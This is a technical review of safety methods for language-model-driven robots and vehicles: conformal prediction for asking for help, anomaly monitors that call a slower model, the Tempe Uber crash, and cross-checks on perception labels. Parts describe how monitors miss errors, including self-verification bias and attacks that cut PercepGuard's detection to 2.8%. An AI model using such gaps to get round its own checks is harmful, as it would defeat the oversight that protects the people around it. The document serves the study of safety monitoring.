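*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduced conformal prediction to robots that plan in language. Its system, KnowNo, gives a language model a written description of the scene and a person's instruction. The model writes four possible next steps, and the software adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The confidence scores are the model's probabilities for the letters A to E. Scoring letters avoids comparing the probabilities of whole sentences, which depend heavily on sentence length. The fifth option also helps when the right answer isn't among the model's four, a case that a fixed list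 of contexts can't handle. If more than one option remains, a person picks the right one, or halts the robot if none is right.

Tasks with several steps need a different kind of calibration because what the robot does at one step affects what it sees at the next. KnowNo therefore treats each task as one calibration example and scores it by the model's lowest confidence in any correct step, so that the guarantee covers the whole task.

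Ren and colleagues compared KnowNo with five simpler methods. *Simple Set* adds options in order of confidence until their combined confidence exceeds the target success rate. *Ensemble Set* does the same, but measures confidence by how often the model picks each option across 20 differently worded prompts. *Prompt Set* prompts the model to list the plausible options, *Binary* prompts it to state whether it is certain, and *No Help* always takes the top option.

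In simulation, a robot arm moved blocks and bowls according to instructions that were vague about the object ("receptacle" for a bowl), the number ("a few blocks") or the position ("next to the green bowl"). With a target success rate of 85% and 200 trials per method for each kind of vagueness, KnowNo stayed closest to the target overall. The other methods strayed further from it as the instructions became more ambiguous. Ensemble Set did well at looser targets, but it took 20 times as much computation. In some scenes none of its 20 prompts produced the right option, so that option scored zero and lowering the cut-off couldn't recover it.

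A real robot arm then sorted toy food according to a simulated person's tastes, which the prompt only partly described. Ren and colleagues set a target success rate of 75% and ran 50 trials each for KnowNo and Simple Set.

| Method | Correct plan | Task completed | Steps with help | Trials with help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 58% | 92% |
| Simple Set | 76% | 72% | 72% | 100% |
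| No Help | 41% | 38% | 0% | 0% |

The 74% success rate is consistent with the target, because chance alone typically moves a result from 50 trials by about six percentage points. KnowNo asked for help in 46 of its 50 trials, so most of its improvement over No Help came from the person's answers. Thirteen trials failed and the robot asked no questions in only four, so at least nine failures came in trials where it had asked for help. One question per task is not enough if the robot can be confidently wrong at another step.

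Simple Set needed a nominal error rate of 42% to match KnowNo's planning in simulation. At a nominal 25%, it would have asked for help at 87% of steps. An uncalibrated cut-off is therefore a poor guide to a robot's actual error rate.

A mobile robot in an office kitchen faced decisions closer to context assignment. Asked to put "the bowl" in the microwave, it had to choose between a metal bowl and a plastic one. With a target of 85%, KnowNo planned correctly in 87% of trials and asked for help in 67%. When Ren and colleagues replaced the language model with GPT-3.5, a weaker model biased towards the letters D and E, KnowNo still planned correctly in 87% of trials but asked for help in 86%. This is consistent with the theory that a weaker model makes the robot ask for help more often but doesn't increase its errors.

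These studies measured how well a robot resolves unclear instructions. The same calculation would work if the options were contexts, but a human's answer may be less reliable. People who give vague instructions usually know what they meant, while an operator looking at a camera image of a hallway may not know whether there is a fire.

### What the guarantee assumes

KnowNo's guarantee assumes that the description of the scene is correct. If the perception software leaves out the smoke, the language model chooses among actions for a hallway without smoke, and calibration can't correct the omission. Likewise, if a planner in the Cruise car had received "side impact" as a fact, it could have been perfectly calibrated and still chosen to pull over.

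New scenes must also resemble the calibration scenes, the person must answer correctly, and the robot must be able to carry out the chosen step. In the kitchen, KnowNo planned correctly in 87% of trials but completed the task in only 76%. *Probabilistically Correct Language-based Multi-Robot Planning using Conformal Prediction* (2024) extends the method to teams. Each robot has its own prediction set, so the operator can see which one needs help, but it too assumes that the robots execute their skills successfully.

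Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, removed this last assumption. Their robot samples ten possible movements, predicts the outcome of each and has a VLM choose among descriptions of those outcomes or "none of the above". If several options remain, the robot asks what the person wants. If only "none of the above" remains, it asks the person to correct its movements and learns from the corrections. Asking raised success on ambiguous instructions by a further 15% compared with an uncalibrated version.

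The choice of confidence score strongly affected how many questions the robot asked. When the VLM reasoned step by step before giving its probabilities, the robot often asked in nearly every case, although similar prompting had improved calibration in the Minecraft study by Yu and colleagues. Yuan and colleagues got better results by having the VLM first guess what the person might want and then score the options for each guess.

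Conformal methods can lead to too many requests for help even when they work as intended. *Introspective Planning* (2024), which gives the model worked examples of reasoning about ambiguity, found its conformal version more conservative than letting the model choose the plausible options directly. The direct version performed better on the paper's measures but lacked the conformal guarantee. In *CoFineLLM*, Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros (2025) trained the language model to produce smaller sets of options. Their training penalises a set with several options only if the right one is among them, so the model first learns to include the right option and then to leave out the others. This reduced requests for help compared with other training methods.

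### Calibrating perception itself

*Perceive With Confidence* (Mei, Dixit and colleagues, 2025) addresses the assumption that perception is correct. In the study, a four-legged robot crossed a room full of chairs using an existing detector that draws boxes around obstacles. Each room's nonconformity score is how far the boxes must expand to cover every visible part of the chairs. With 400 simulated rooms and a permitted error rate of 15%, the boxes had to expand by 0.75 metres on each side.

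They calculated this distance for the worst of 400 sampled positions in each room, because the planner's decisions determine the angles from which the robot sees the chairs. A baseline that averaged errors over positions enlarged the boxes by only 0.05 metres and missed obstacles more often than permitted at every level tested. In 100 simulated rooms, the robot using the larger boxes had no collisions.

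On the real robot, 90% of runs at 0.4 metres per second were safe across 30 room layouts, while the baseline hit a chair in half of them. At 1.5 metres per second, the robot collided in three of 15 runs, or 20%, compared with the 15% allowed. A true rate of 15% would produce at least three collisions in 15 runs about 40% of the time, so the result is weak evidence about whether the guarantee held. The robot reached its goal in just over half of the fast runs. Large boxes can also close off gaps that are wide enough to walk through, and in one simulated room they left the robot stuck.

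The guarantee covers the positions of obstacles, and Mei and colleagues leave labels such as "pedestrian" and "bicyclist" to future work. A similar method might have helped the Cruise car, because a wider range of possible impact positions could have included the front of the car. However, the calibration doesn't account for anything the robot can't see, and most of the pedestrian was hidden from the car's lidars. The method also assumes that obstacles stay still.

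### When new scenes differ from the calibration scenes

Calibrating for the worst position protects the robot against unfamiliar viewpoints, but not against unfamiliar kinds of room. Feliren and colleagues tested a larger change: they calibrated navigation models in buildings the models had trained on, then tested them in new ones. At first, they treated every step as a separate calibration example. DUET's sets were meant to include the right move at 70% of steps, but did so at only 60.8%, and contained one move on average. The robot would hardly ever have asked for help, despite often being wrong. Most calibration steps were easy, which pushed the cut-off so high that usually only the top move remained. The change of building may also have contributed to the shortfall.

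Their method, ENCP, instead uses the worst step of each route, much as KnowNo does, and relaxes the cut-off at steps where the model is less confident. With ENCP, DUET's sets contained the right move at 89.7% of steps but held 5.2 moves on average. ENCP met its target for the average step in every combination of model and dataset that Feliren and colleagues reported.

The results for whole routes were worse. When the calibration and test routes were random samples from the same pool, the share of routes on which every set contained the right move was within 0.2 percentage points of the target. In new buildings, that share fell below the target in all but one combination. Whole-route results are more relevant to context errors, because a robot that reads its context correctly at 95% of steps can still injure someone at one of the other steps.

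A robot can also cause a distribution shift. In *Who Moved My Distribution?*, Binny and Dixit (2025) note that when a robot becomes more cautious, the people or vehicles around it react to the change. In the hallway, visitors might start cutting in front of a robot that always gives way, so the crowd no longer behaves as it did during calibration. They propose recalibrating repeatedly as the robot's behaviour changes, and give conditions under which this process stabilises.

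Wang and colleagues report that their trained planner remained robust in hardware tests with tasks and environments unlike those used for training and calibration. But the formal guarantee doesn't cover such cases, so success with one kind of change is weak evidence that the planner will handle another.

*CPNav* (Chen, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) avoids human help. Its robot searches unfamiliar buildings for an object, and if no direction passes the cut-off, it goes back and tries another. Its success rate improved by 6.2% and 12.4% in relative terms on two sets of simulated buildings, and by 24.9% on a real robot, though over only 24 real runs. The permitted error rate was 30% in simulation and 45% on the real robot, which would be far too high for most safety decisions. Backtracking suits this task because searching the wrong room only wastes time. It would not have helped the Cruise car,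 whose first movement after the crash caused the harm.

### Average guarantees and rare contexts

Like expected calibration error, an average guarantee can hide complete failure in a rare context, even if new scenes match the calibration scenes perfectly. If 2% of hallway scenes are evacuations, prediction sets that contain the right context in every scene except the evacuations would be correct 98% of the time, above a 90% target.

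Collecting more examples doesn't solve this problem if evacuations remain just as rare. A set of 400 calibration scenes would include about eight evacuations. The cut-off would be the 361st smallest score, leaving 39 above it. All eight evacuations could be among those 39, and the calibration would still be valid.

Yuan and colleagues made this easier to detect by reporting results separately for clear instructions, ambiguous ones and tasks that the robot couldn't do. However, they used one cut-off for all three, so the guarantee still applied only to the three types combined. They also tested only 40 cases, 20 of them ambiguous, and drew them from the same distribution as the calibration cases, so they didn't test the method under distribution shift.

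A stronger approach is to calibrate each context separately. The designer computes one cut-off from evacuations, another from shift changes, and likewise for every other context. The robot then compares each possible context's score with that context's cut-off. Suppose the designer has data from 19 real emergencies, and the 18th smallest nonconformity score among them is 0.97. "Real emergency" then stays in the set whenever its confidence is at least 0.03. It had a confidence of 0.04 in the earlier fire, so the robot would now ask. The robot would also ask in many ordinary scenes, because the model is bad at recognising emergencies.

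*Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes a similar method for drones. Its warning system compares the drone's current state with states in which earlier flights went wrong, and uses only those unsafe states for calibration. The error rate therefore limits the share of unsafe flights that get no warning, however rare unsafe flights are. In one simulated test, the drone crashed in 52% of the original flights. After calibration on 25 unsafe flights with a permitted miss rate of 20%, it had no collisions in 50 new flights. The method also uses safe flights to reduce false alarms without weakening the limit on misses.

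With N unsafe examples, the smallest miss rate this method can enforce is 1/(N + 1), which is about 4% for 25 flights and 11% for a hospital with eight recorded evacuations. A 1% limit would require 99 evacuations. If evacuations make up 2% of scenes, the designer would have to collect about 5,000 scenes to find that many. The designer can't simply use staged drills as the missing examples when the robot has to tell drills from real emergencies.

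## A second look by a slower model

If a hospital robot mistakes a fire for a shift change with a confidence of 0.93, that score will exceed most cut-offs. Catching the mistake requires a second pass over the same scene before the robot acts or continues. A larger model usually does this, but it is too slow to examine every camera image, so the designer has to decide what triggers it, what information it receives, which decisions it may make and what the robot does while it waits.

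If the robot calls the slower model only when its confidence score is low, it never rechecks a confident mistake. The slower model can instead run at fixed intervals, whatever the robot's confidence, or a fast detector can call it when a scene looks unlike anything the robot has handled before.

### Traffic lights on a truck

*Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models* (Elhafsi, Sinha and colleagues, 2023) tested a monitor that ran at fixed intervals. Two real faults in Tesla cars prompted the study. The driving software had disengaged behind a truck carrying switched-off traffic lights and braked for pictures of stop signs on billboards. The paper calls such a scene a *semantic anomaly*, an unusual combination of familiar objects that misleads the system as a whole. The software recognised the lights and signs correctly but treated them as if they controlled traffic. This is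 a context misclassification, so the study comes closer than most to testing a safeguard against context errors.

Twice a second, an object detector turned the camera image into a list of objects and their surroundings, such as "near the road". The language model text-davinci-003 received this list with a few worked examples and reasoned step by step about whether anything in the scene might cause unsafe behaviour. It didn't receive the image or any information about what the car's software was doing. It could raise an alarm, but the alarm didn't control the car.

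The tests used CARLA, a driving simulator. The car came across billboards showing stop signs, trucks carrying traffic lights, and objects that don't belong on a road, such as an elephant. The anomalies made the car stop in dangerous places, including the middle of junctions. The monitor caught 46 of the 50 anomalies: 15 of 16 stop signs, 16 of 19 traffic lights and all 15 strange objects. It also raised a false alarm on 22% of images with no anomaly in view. In ordinary traffic-light scenes the rate was 46%, or almost one false alarm a second.

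The scoring rule favoured the monitor because a single alarm while an anomaly was in view counted as a catch, whereas false alarms were counted image by image. A monitor that flagged 22% of images at random would catch about 92% of anomalies that stayed in view for ten images. Chance probably doesn't explain most of the result, though, because a detector of visually unusual scenes had a similar false-alarm rate (21%) and caught only 48% of anomalies under the same rule. With perfect scene descriptions, the language model caught all 50 anomalies and its false-alarm rate fell to 8%. Most of its mistakes therefore came from the object detector, which sometimes described a real stop sign as a picture on a billboard.

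Elhafsi and colleagues also tested SCOD, a method that estimates how uncertain an object detector is about its output. SCOD caught only 30% of the anomalies and two of the 16 billboard signs, because the detector was justifiably confident that it had detected a stop sign. But SCOD did better than the language model at finding the detector's actual errors. It caught 80% of them and the language model caught 9%, both with false-alarm rates above 40%. A robot that uses a second pass to reason about context therefore still needs a check on its perception.

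In another experiment, a simulated robot arm had to put blocks into bowls with a distracting object on the table. The language model flagged 86% of the objects that people considered confusing and 16% of those they considered harmless. It missed some objects because it worked from text. For example, it did not flag a light brown hat near an orange bowl because the colour names differed. Its warnings also predicted the arm's failures poorly, partly because the arm failed in about 30% of trials even without a distraction.

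### How AESOP divides the work

Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues (2024), in *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models*, built a system called AESOP that calls the slow model only when a scene looks unfamiliar. The designer first collects observations from runs that went well. A language model converts a description of each one into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that tends to be similar for descriptions with similar meanings. The robot stores these embeddings, and during operation it compares the embedding of the current scene, e, with each stored one, e_i:

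similarity(e, e_i) = (e · e_i) / (|e| × |e_i|)

The result is 1 if the two lists point in the same direction, and lower the more their directions differ. In the simplest version, the anomaly score is the highest similarity with its sign reversed, so unfamiliar scenes get higher scores. Most of the published results use the five closest matches instead of one.

To set the threshold, the designer scores each stored scene against all the others and takes the 95% quantile of the scores. With 1,000 stored hallway scenes, 950 score at or below the threshold. If the threshold is −0.90, a new scene whose closest match has a similarity of 0.97 scores −0.97 and passes. A scene with a closest match of 0.82 scores −0.82, which is above the threshold, so it triggers the slow model.

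About 5% of ordinary scenes will also exceed this threshold. At ten checks a second, that averages one false alarm every two seconds, although the alarms would come in bursts because consecutive images are similar. A robot whose slow model needs several seconds to answer could spend much of its time waiting. Sinha and colleagues suggest that the robot could learn from the slow model's answers, so that the same harmless but unfamiliar sight doesn't set off a second alarm.

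The slow model receives a text description of the scene and a list of permitted responses. It can let the robot carry on or choose a recovery the designer has prepared, such as landing in a particular field. It can't invent a manoeuvre, so a bad answer can do only limited harm as long as every recovery on the list is reasonably safe.

The planner keeps these recoveries available while the slow model reasons. At each step it computes a path to the goal and a path to each available recovery area. If the slow model may need up to K steps to answer, the recovery paths must all use the same commands over that period:

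u_i(t + k) = u_j(t + k) for every pair of recoveries i and j, and every k from 0 to K

Here u_i(t + k) is the command at time t + k on the path to recovery area i. After an alarm, the robot follows the part the recovery paths share, so it can still reach any of those areas when the slower model answers. This usually makes it slow down. Before an alarm, the path to the goal has to share only its first command with the recovery paths, so the robot can fly almost normally.

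Sinha and colleagues prove that the robot will reach the area the slow model chooses within a fixed time of the alarm, provided that the model answers within K steps and the robot moves as its planner predicts. The proof doesn't cover cases where the slow model chooses wrongly or a dangerous scene never triggers an alarm.

### What the tests of AESOP found

The fast detector's first test used written scenes from three domains: a warehouse arm sorting objects, a robotaxi and an air taxi. The air taxi was the hardest because some anomalies were close to normal scenes, such as a swarming flock where a flying bird would have been normal. The detector classified 94% of air-taxi scenes correctly with embeddings from Mistral, a 7-billion-parameter model, and 93% with embeddings from MPNet, which has only 110 million parameters. GPT-4 got 86% right with step-by-step reasoning and 75% without.

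The detector also did better than GPT-4 in the other two domains once its stored scenes covered enough of the normal objects and combinations. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because GPT-4 had no access to those scenes, but it suggests that a small model with stored scenes from a particular place can outperform a much larger one at recognising what is unusual there.

Sinha and colleagues then tested how well different slow models separated dangerous anomalies from harmless ones. The table gives the share of each kind of anomaly that each model flagged as needing a recovery.

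| Slow model | Air taxi: dangerous / harmless | Warehouse: dangerous / harmless |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, step by step | 89% / 10% | 100% / 0% |
| GPT-4, direct answer | 65% / 6% | 100% / 0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, step by step | 82% / 28% | 100% / 52% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, direct answer | 97% / 54% | 100% / 73% |
| Llama 2 (7B), direct answer | 52% / 46% | not tested |

These models are several generations old, so their ranking is now mainly of historical interest. The difference between domains is more likely to matter for newer models, since perfect results on leaking bleach bottles and smoking batteries did not carry over to the subtler air-taxi scenes.

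The driving test reused the CARLA scenes. With perfect lists of the objects in view, the Mistral detector caught 95% of anomalies with a false-alarm rate of 5%. A detector using CLIP, a model that can embed images directly, caught 86% at the same false-alarm rate. But when the stored images came only from routes without anomalies, CLIP's false-alarm rate rose to 57% because it also reacted to unfamiliar surroundings. A hospital robot using the same method might send nearly every scene to the slow model after moving to a new wing.

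In 500 simulated drone flights, AESOP always reached the recovery area the slow model had chosen. A planner that kept recovery paths open but ignored the slow model's delay succeeded in 23% of flights, and one that planned a recovery only after receiving the answer succeeded in 15%. These figures measure whether the drone could reach the chosen area, not whether the choice was a good one. The simulation also assumed that the slow model would answer within 1.5 seconds. In the timing tests, GPT-3.5 Turbo averaged 3.1 seconds and GPT-4 averaged 18.9, so neither would usually have met that limit.

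Sinha and colleagues used GPT-3.5 Turbo as the slow model for a real drone, and measured its response times before choosing its time limit. When another drone was on the landing pad, their drone diverted to a second pad, and when both pads were taken, it went to a holding zone. An unfamiliar keyboard on the ground triggered the fast detector, but the slow model correctly let the landing continue.

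Object detection and embedding together took 0.053 seconds on the drone's onboard computer. The claim that AESOP's detector runs at about 20 Hz (20 times a second), 357 times faster than querying GPT-4, is based on this time. But the detector only measures how unfamiliar a scene is, while GPT-4 wrote out its reasoning.

A second pass that starts only when a scene looks unfamiliar can also miss context errors. If people leaving during a fire look like staff changing shifts, the scene will closely match the robot's stored experience and the second pass won't start.

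### Later systems

In *Vision Foundation Model Embedding-Based Semantic Anomaly Detection*, Ronecker, Foutter and colleagues (2025) reused the CARLA scenes to test GPT-4o, which can examine images directly. It flagged only 33% of images with an anomaly in view, including 30% of those with traffic lights on trucks and 12% of those with stop signs on billboards. Its false-alarm rate was 3%. The detection rates are hard to compare with the 92% from 2023 because Ronecker and colleagues scored every image separately, so a truck flagged in one image out of ten counted as one catch and nine misses. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may do better.

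The best embedding method compared each object with objects from normal scenes. It flagged 44% of anomalous images overall, 54% of those with trucks and 17% of those with billboards, with 17% false alarms. A simpler version sometimes flagged only the truck, a Tesla Cybertruck that did not appear in the stored images. This counts as a success even though it has nothing to do with the traffic light.

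AESOP depends on text descriptions, which caused difficulty on a robotic crane. *Adaptive World-Models for Anomaly Recognition (AWARE)* (2026) describes an attempt to run AESOP on the crane's joint readings and commands. The embeddings barely differed between situations until the researchers converted the numbers into phrases such as "very slow" and "fast".

*Foundation models on the bridge* (2025) applies the fast-and-slow design to ships. In one of its examples, a diver's flag means there are people in the water, which a system that uses only the shapes of obstacles would miss. A VLM either chooses a cautious manoeuvre from a set of paths that stay on water or holds the ship in position. A human can override it at any time. The VLM outperformed methods based only on geometry and kept the ship further from fires.

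The robot in *Don't Fool Me Twice* (2026) stores examples of past hazards instead of normal scenes. After something disturbs the robot, a VLM infers the cause and adds it to a library, which a fast detector searches for matches. This could reduce needless second passes in unfamiliar but harmless places. However, the robot has to encounter a hazard before it can recognise it, which is unacceptable if the first encounter could injure someone.

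### What the delay costs

A robot that keeps moving while it waits for a slow model needs more clear space in front of it. In Or's warehouse example, the robot moves at 1.2 metres per second, so every extra second of delay adds 1.2 metres to its stopping distance.

| Delay | Stopping distance |
|---|---|
| 0.25 seconds | 0.95 metres |
| 2 seconds | 3.05 metres |
| 3.1 seconds (GPT-3.5 Turbo in the drone study) | 4.37 metres |
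| 18.9 seconds (GPT-4 in the drone study) | 23.3 metres |

The robot can avoid the extra distance by braking as soon as the second pass begins. It still needs only 0.95 metres to stop, but it loses time while the slow model runs. It can also slow down in advance. With 0.95 metres of clear floor and a two-second delay, it could travel safely at about 0.35 metres per second.

Faster monitors exist, but they measure different things. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey, describes one that can detect unusual movements in under 100 milliseconds, while misunderstandings about meaning require slower reasoning. *Progress Probes P²* (2026) reports a monitor that is five to 20,000 times faster than an external foundation model. It estimates task progress from the robot's own activations, so it doesn't check the context.

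### The Tempe crash

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian (*Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, 2019).

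| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the neighbouring lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between stationary and along the lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the neighbouring lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
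| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

Each time the classification changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path, so a woman walking steadily across the road kept appearing as a new, stationary object. The design also made no allowance for people crossing away from a crosswalk, so the crash combined a perception error with a wrong assumption about the situation. The alternating labels were themselves a sign of doubt. A second pass that kept the earlier positions could have shown that something was moving across the road, even without identifying it.

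At 1.2 seconds before impact, the software recognised an emergency and began what Uber called action suppression. It held back the brakes for one second while it verified the hazard and looked for another path, a delay the human operator could end by taking over. It did not alert the operator when the delay began. Uber had added the delay because it feared that false alarms would cause extreme manoeuvres. The car travelled about 19 metres during that second. By then, the permitted braking could not prevent the collision, and the software was not designed to brake hard just to reduce its severity, so it sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The car hit her at 39 miles per hour.

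Removing the delay alone would probably not have prevented the collision. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that braking from the start of that second would have reduced the impact speed only to about 35 miles per hour, because Uber also limited how quickly braking could increase. With the higher limit Uber adopted later, the impact speed would have been about 23 miles per hour. The software lost much more time earlier, taking 4.4 seconds from first detecting her to recognising that she was in danger.

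Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes and to allow for pedestrians crossing anywhere. In Uber's simulation, the new software braked more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the crash. Volvo, which built the car, simulated its standard emergency braking, which Uber had disabled during automated driving. The braking system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and reduced the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three, though Volvo assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

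Uber also removed action suppression and reported no increase in false alarms. However, it had lowered its top testing speed from 45 to 25 miles per hour, so the result may not hold at the original speed. The NTSB determined that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's inadequate safety procedures among the contributing factors.

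### Asking the same model again

A second pass is worth the delay only if it corrects mistakes, and recent studies give little reason to think that simply asking a VLM to look again will do so. *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?* (2026) tested 15 VLMs by swapping the image after a model had written something like "let me check the figure again". The models consistently missed the change and kept reasoning about the original picture. Versions trained to reason at length did worse than the ordinary ones.

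A second check may work better if the model receives the image again. *ReGround* (2026), which trains models to re-examine pictures, found that its training data helped negligibly unless the model also received the image a second time. A robot's second pass should therefore include a fresh image instead of relying on text from the first pass.

Models also tend to keep their first answer. According to *Learning Self-Correction in Vision-Language Models via Rollout Augmentation* (2026), prompting VLMs to correct themselves rarely changes a wrong answer to a right one or the reverse. So if a robot's model answers "crowded" twice, the second answer is weak evidence that the first was right. *Toward More Reliable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) observes that models told to double-check an answer often defend it. Yu and colleagues got better confidence scores in Minecraft by having a separate session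 review each answer, but a better score does not itself correct a wrong answer.

When VLMs do correct themselves, they may not be relying on the image. *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) describes a model that reconsidered whether a kite was lower than a volleyball because kites usually fly high. A robot that reasoned this way could change a correct "evacuation" to "shift change" because shift changes are more common.

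### Using another model or another view

The best evidence for using a different model comes from *Verification Mirage* (2026), a study of questions about medical images. It measured how often each model accepted answers known to be wrong, both its own and those of other models. Even after adjusting for how lenient each model was in general and how readily the others accepted its errors, every model was more likely to accept a wrong answer if it had produced that answer itself. The same tendency could affect a robot's context labels, but the study didn't test this.

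The second model also has to be good at finding errors. *Hard2Verify* (2025) tested how well models check mathematical solutions. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the most trouble finding errors in its own solutions, but GPT-5 also had the most trouble with Gemini's, so changing the reviewer did not remove the difficulty. Claude Sonnet 4, a weaker reviewer, marked nearly everything as correct, whichever model had written it.

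Two reviewers may find different problems. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) describes a code review in which the model that wrote the code found 15 issues and a different model found six, with four in common. One of the issues that only the second model found could crash the program. Nobody independently checked the findings, so the counts don't show which reviewer was more accurate.

*VeriHarness* (2026) explains that the same model can still be useful as a checker because it may have new evidence or a narrower question to answer. For example, asking "Is this traffic light attached to the truck?" instead of "Are you sure?" directs the model to the fact that decides the context.

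There is less evidence about new viewpoints. *Toward More Reliable Artificial Intelligence* proposes cropping the image around the parts the model is unsure about and examining them again. This could reveal a small detail, but it can't add anything outside the original frame. A robot could turn its camera or move to the side to see what is holding up a traffic light, although moving is risky while the robot is unsure of its context. The Cruise car would not have needed to move for a better view, because the pedestrian's lower legs were visible to its left side camera throughout.

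## Checking the context against other signals

A cross-check uses a signal that played no part in assigning the context, so, unlike a second look at the same image, it may supply a fact that the image lacks. When a truck is carrying a traffic light, that signal could be the light's movement along the road or a map that shows no junction nearby.

Suppose a robot misreads 100 of 1,000 scenes. A second model examines the same images and also misreads 100, repeating the robot's mistake in 80 of them. Comparing the two answers exposes 20 errors and produces 20 false alarms. Now suppose a signal that doesn't come from the camera is also wrong in 100 scenes, but its errors are independent of the robot's. It would be wrong in only about 10 of the scenes the robot misreads, so the comparison would expose about 90 errors, but it would also produce about 90 false alarms.

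Real signals are rarely fully independent, but Pikoulis, Mavrokefalidis and Lalos (2026) rely on a weaker version of the same idea in *Report on adversarial, context-aware and anomaly detection techniques*, written for GuardAI, an EU-funded project on securing AI in vehicles and drones. They assume that failures tend to be less consistent across different views, sensors, tasks and machines.

| Cross-check | Input | Rule for disagreement | Output | Typical false alarm |
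|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motion | An object's label and its path over several images | The path fits another label better | A warning about that object | A person on an electric scooter |
| Scene | An object's label and its surroundings | The object rarely appears in such surroundings | A warning about that object | Hospital beds in a car park during an evacuation |
| Sensors | Camera, lidar or sound data from the same moment | One sensor detects something that another should also detect but doesn't | A warning that one of the sensors may be wrong | A traffic cone too small for the lidar software |
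| Map, schedule and location | The assigned context and a stored record | The record rules out the context or doesn't list it | A warning that the reading or the record may be wrong | Temporary traffic lights at roadworks |

### Motion

*That Person Moves Like A Car* (Man, Muller and colleagues, 2023) describes PercepGuard, a detector that checks whether an object's label fits the way it moves. A pedestrian, for example, can't keep pace with a car at 40 miles per hour. A car's software normally labels each object, draws a box around it and links the boxes from successive images into a track. PercepGuard uses only the boxes' positions, heights and widths, not the picture inside them. A neural network with a memory of earlier boxes picks the label that best fits the track, and PercepGuard raises an alarm if this differs from the label the software assigned.

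The network needed about five images to classify a track. Man and colleagues report that this takes 0.17 seconds with a camera that records 30 images a second. But their test videos had only five images a second, so five images covered close to a second of movement.

The researchers tested the detector on BDD100K, a collection of real driving videos from the United States, and on simulated driving in CARLA. In most tests, they altered the images so that the software labelled a car as a person. For the road tests, they drove behind a vehicle and used a monitor or projector to display pictures and computed patterns on its back.

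| Test | Attacks caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Real videos | 99.6% to 100% | 5% |
| Simulated driving, with speed data | 99% | 8% |
| Trained on simulation, tested on real videos | 92% | 17% |
| Road tests | 43 of 45 | Not measured |

The road tests are the closest to real use, although human drivers controlled both vehicles and the detector processed the recordings afterwards. The detector missed two of the 45 attacks, so its true detection rate could plausibly be between about 85% and 99%. Both misses were pictures of people displayed while the vehicles were moving at 2 miles per hour, a normal walking speed.

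The 5% false-alarm rate applies to each tracked object. The BDD100K videos last 40 seconds and contain about 80 objects each, so the detector would raise about four false alarms per video if the rate held for all of them. Adding the speed of the car and of the object ahead didn't reduce false alarms in ordinary driving.

An independent test in *Fight Fire with Fire* (2023) found weaker performance. PercepGuard had an F1 score of 0.781 on 147 sequences in which the software mistook cars for pedestrians. A 99% detection rate and a 5% false-alarm rate would give about 0.97 on an even mix of attacked and ordinary sequences. The test used PercepGuard as a baseline for a rival method, which scored slightly higher. Attackers who know how PercepGuard works can do far more damage, and in *FlyTrap* (2025) its detection rate fell to 2.8%.

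All of these figures concern object labels, but the rule might still catch some context errors, because Man and colleagues' detector caught every displayed stop sign that the software had accepted as real. Neither stop signs nor traffic lights should travel down the road, so a detector trained on the movement of traffic lights could flag the one on the truck, even though "traffic light" is the correct label. If the truck were parked, the detector would have no unusual movement to flag.

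A motion check is also of little use when the label is right but the position is slightly wrong. *A First Physical-World Trajectory Prediction Attack via LiDAR-induced Deceptions in Autonomous Driving* (2024) describes an attack that shifted objects' boxes a little without aiming to change their labels. PercepGuard flagged only 4 of 400 such scenes. The Cruise car's error also depended on where the pedestrian was. In Tempe, the software discarded the object's earlier positions whenever its label changed, so a motion check would have had little position history to use.

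### Objects that belong together

A speed-limit sign beside a zebra crossing and a stop line is suspicious, because those markings usually accompany a stop sign. In *Connecting the Dots*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2020) built a system that learns such relationships from photographs. They use "context" to mean an object's surroundings, so their system checks the object's label rather than the kind of situation.

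The system uses an object detector to divide an image into regions and label each one. It then builds a profile of each region from the region's appearance and its relationships with other regions of the same object, other objects, the background and the whole scene. For each label, Li and colleagues trained an *autoencoder*, a network that compresses a profile and tries to reconstruct it. An autoencoder trained on speed-limit signs reconstructs their profiles well but makes larger errors on the profile of a stop sign. If the error exceeds a threshold, the system flags the region.

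Li and colleagues tested this on two large photo collections, PASCAL VOC and COCO. They altered the photos so that the detector mislabelled objects, missed them or reported objects that weren't there. The AUROC ranged from 0.87 to 0.99 across the tests. They also altered 1,000 images of stop signs so that the detector mislabelled them, and measured how many the system caught at different false-alarm rates.

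| False alarms per region | Caught by the full system | Caught without the explicit relationships |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 54% | 33% |
| 1% | 74% | 64% |
| 5% | 89% | 83% |
| 10% | 93% | 91% |

The explicit relationships helped most when the designer could tolerate few false alarms. At a 10% false-alarm rate they made almost no difference, partly because the appearance data already included some information about the surroundings. Another method rechecked each image by simplifying its colours, smoothing it and seeing whether the label changed. At the same false-alarm rate, it caught only 8% of the altered signs, no better than flagging regions at random.

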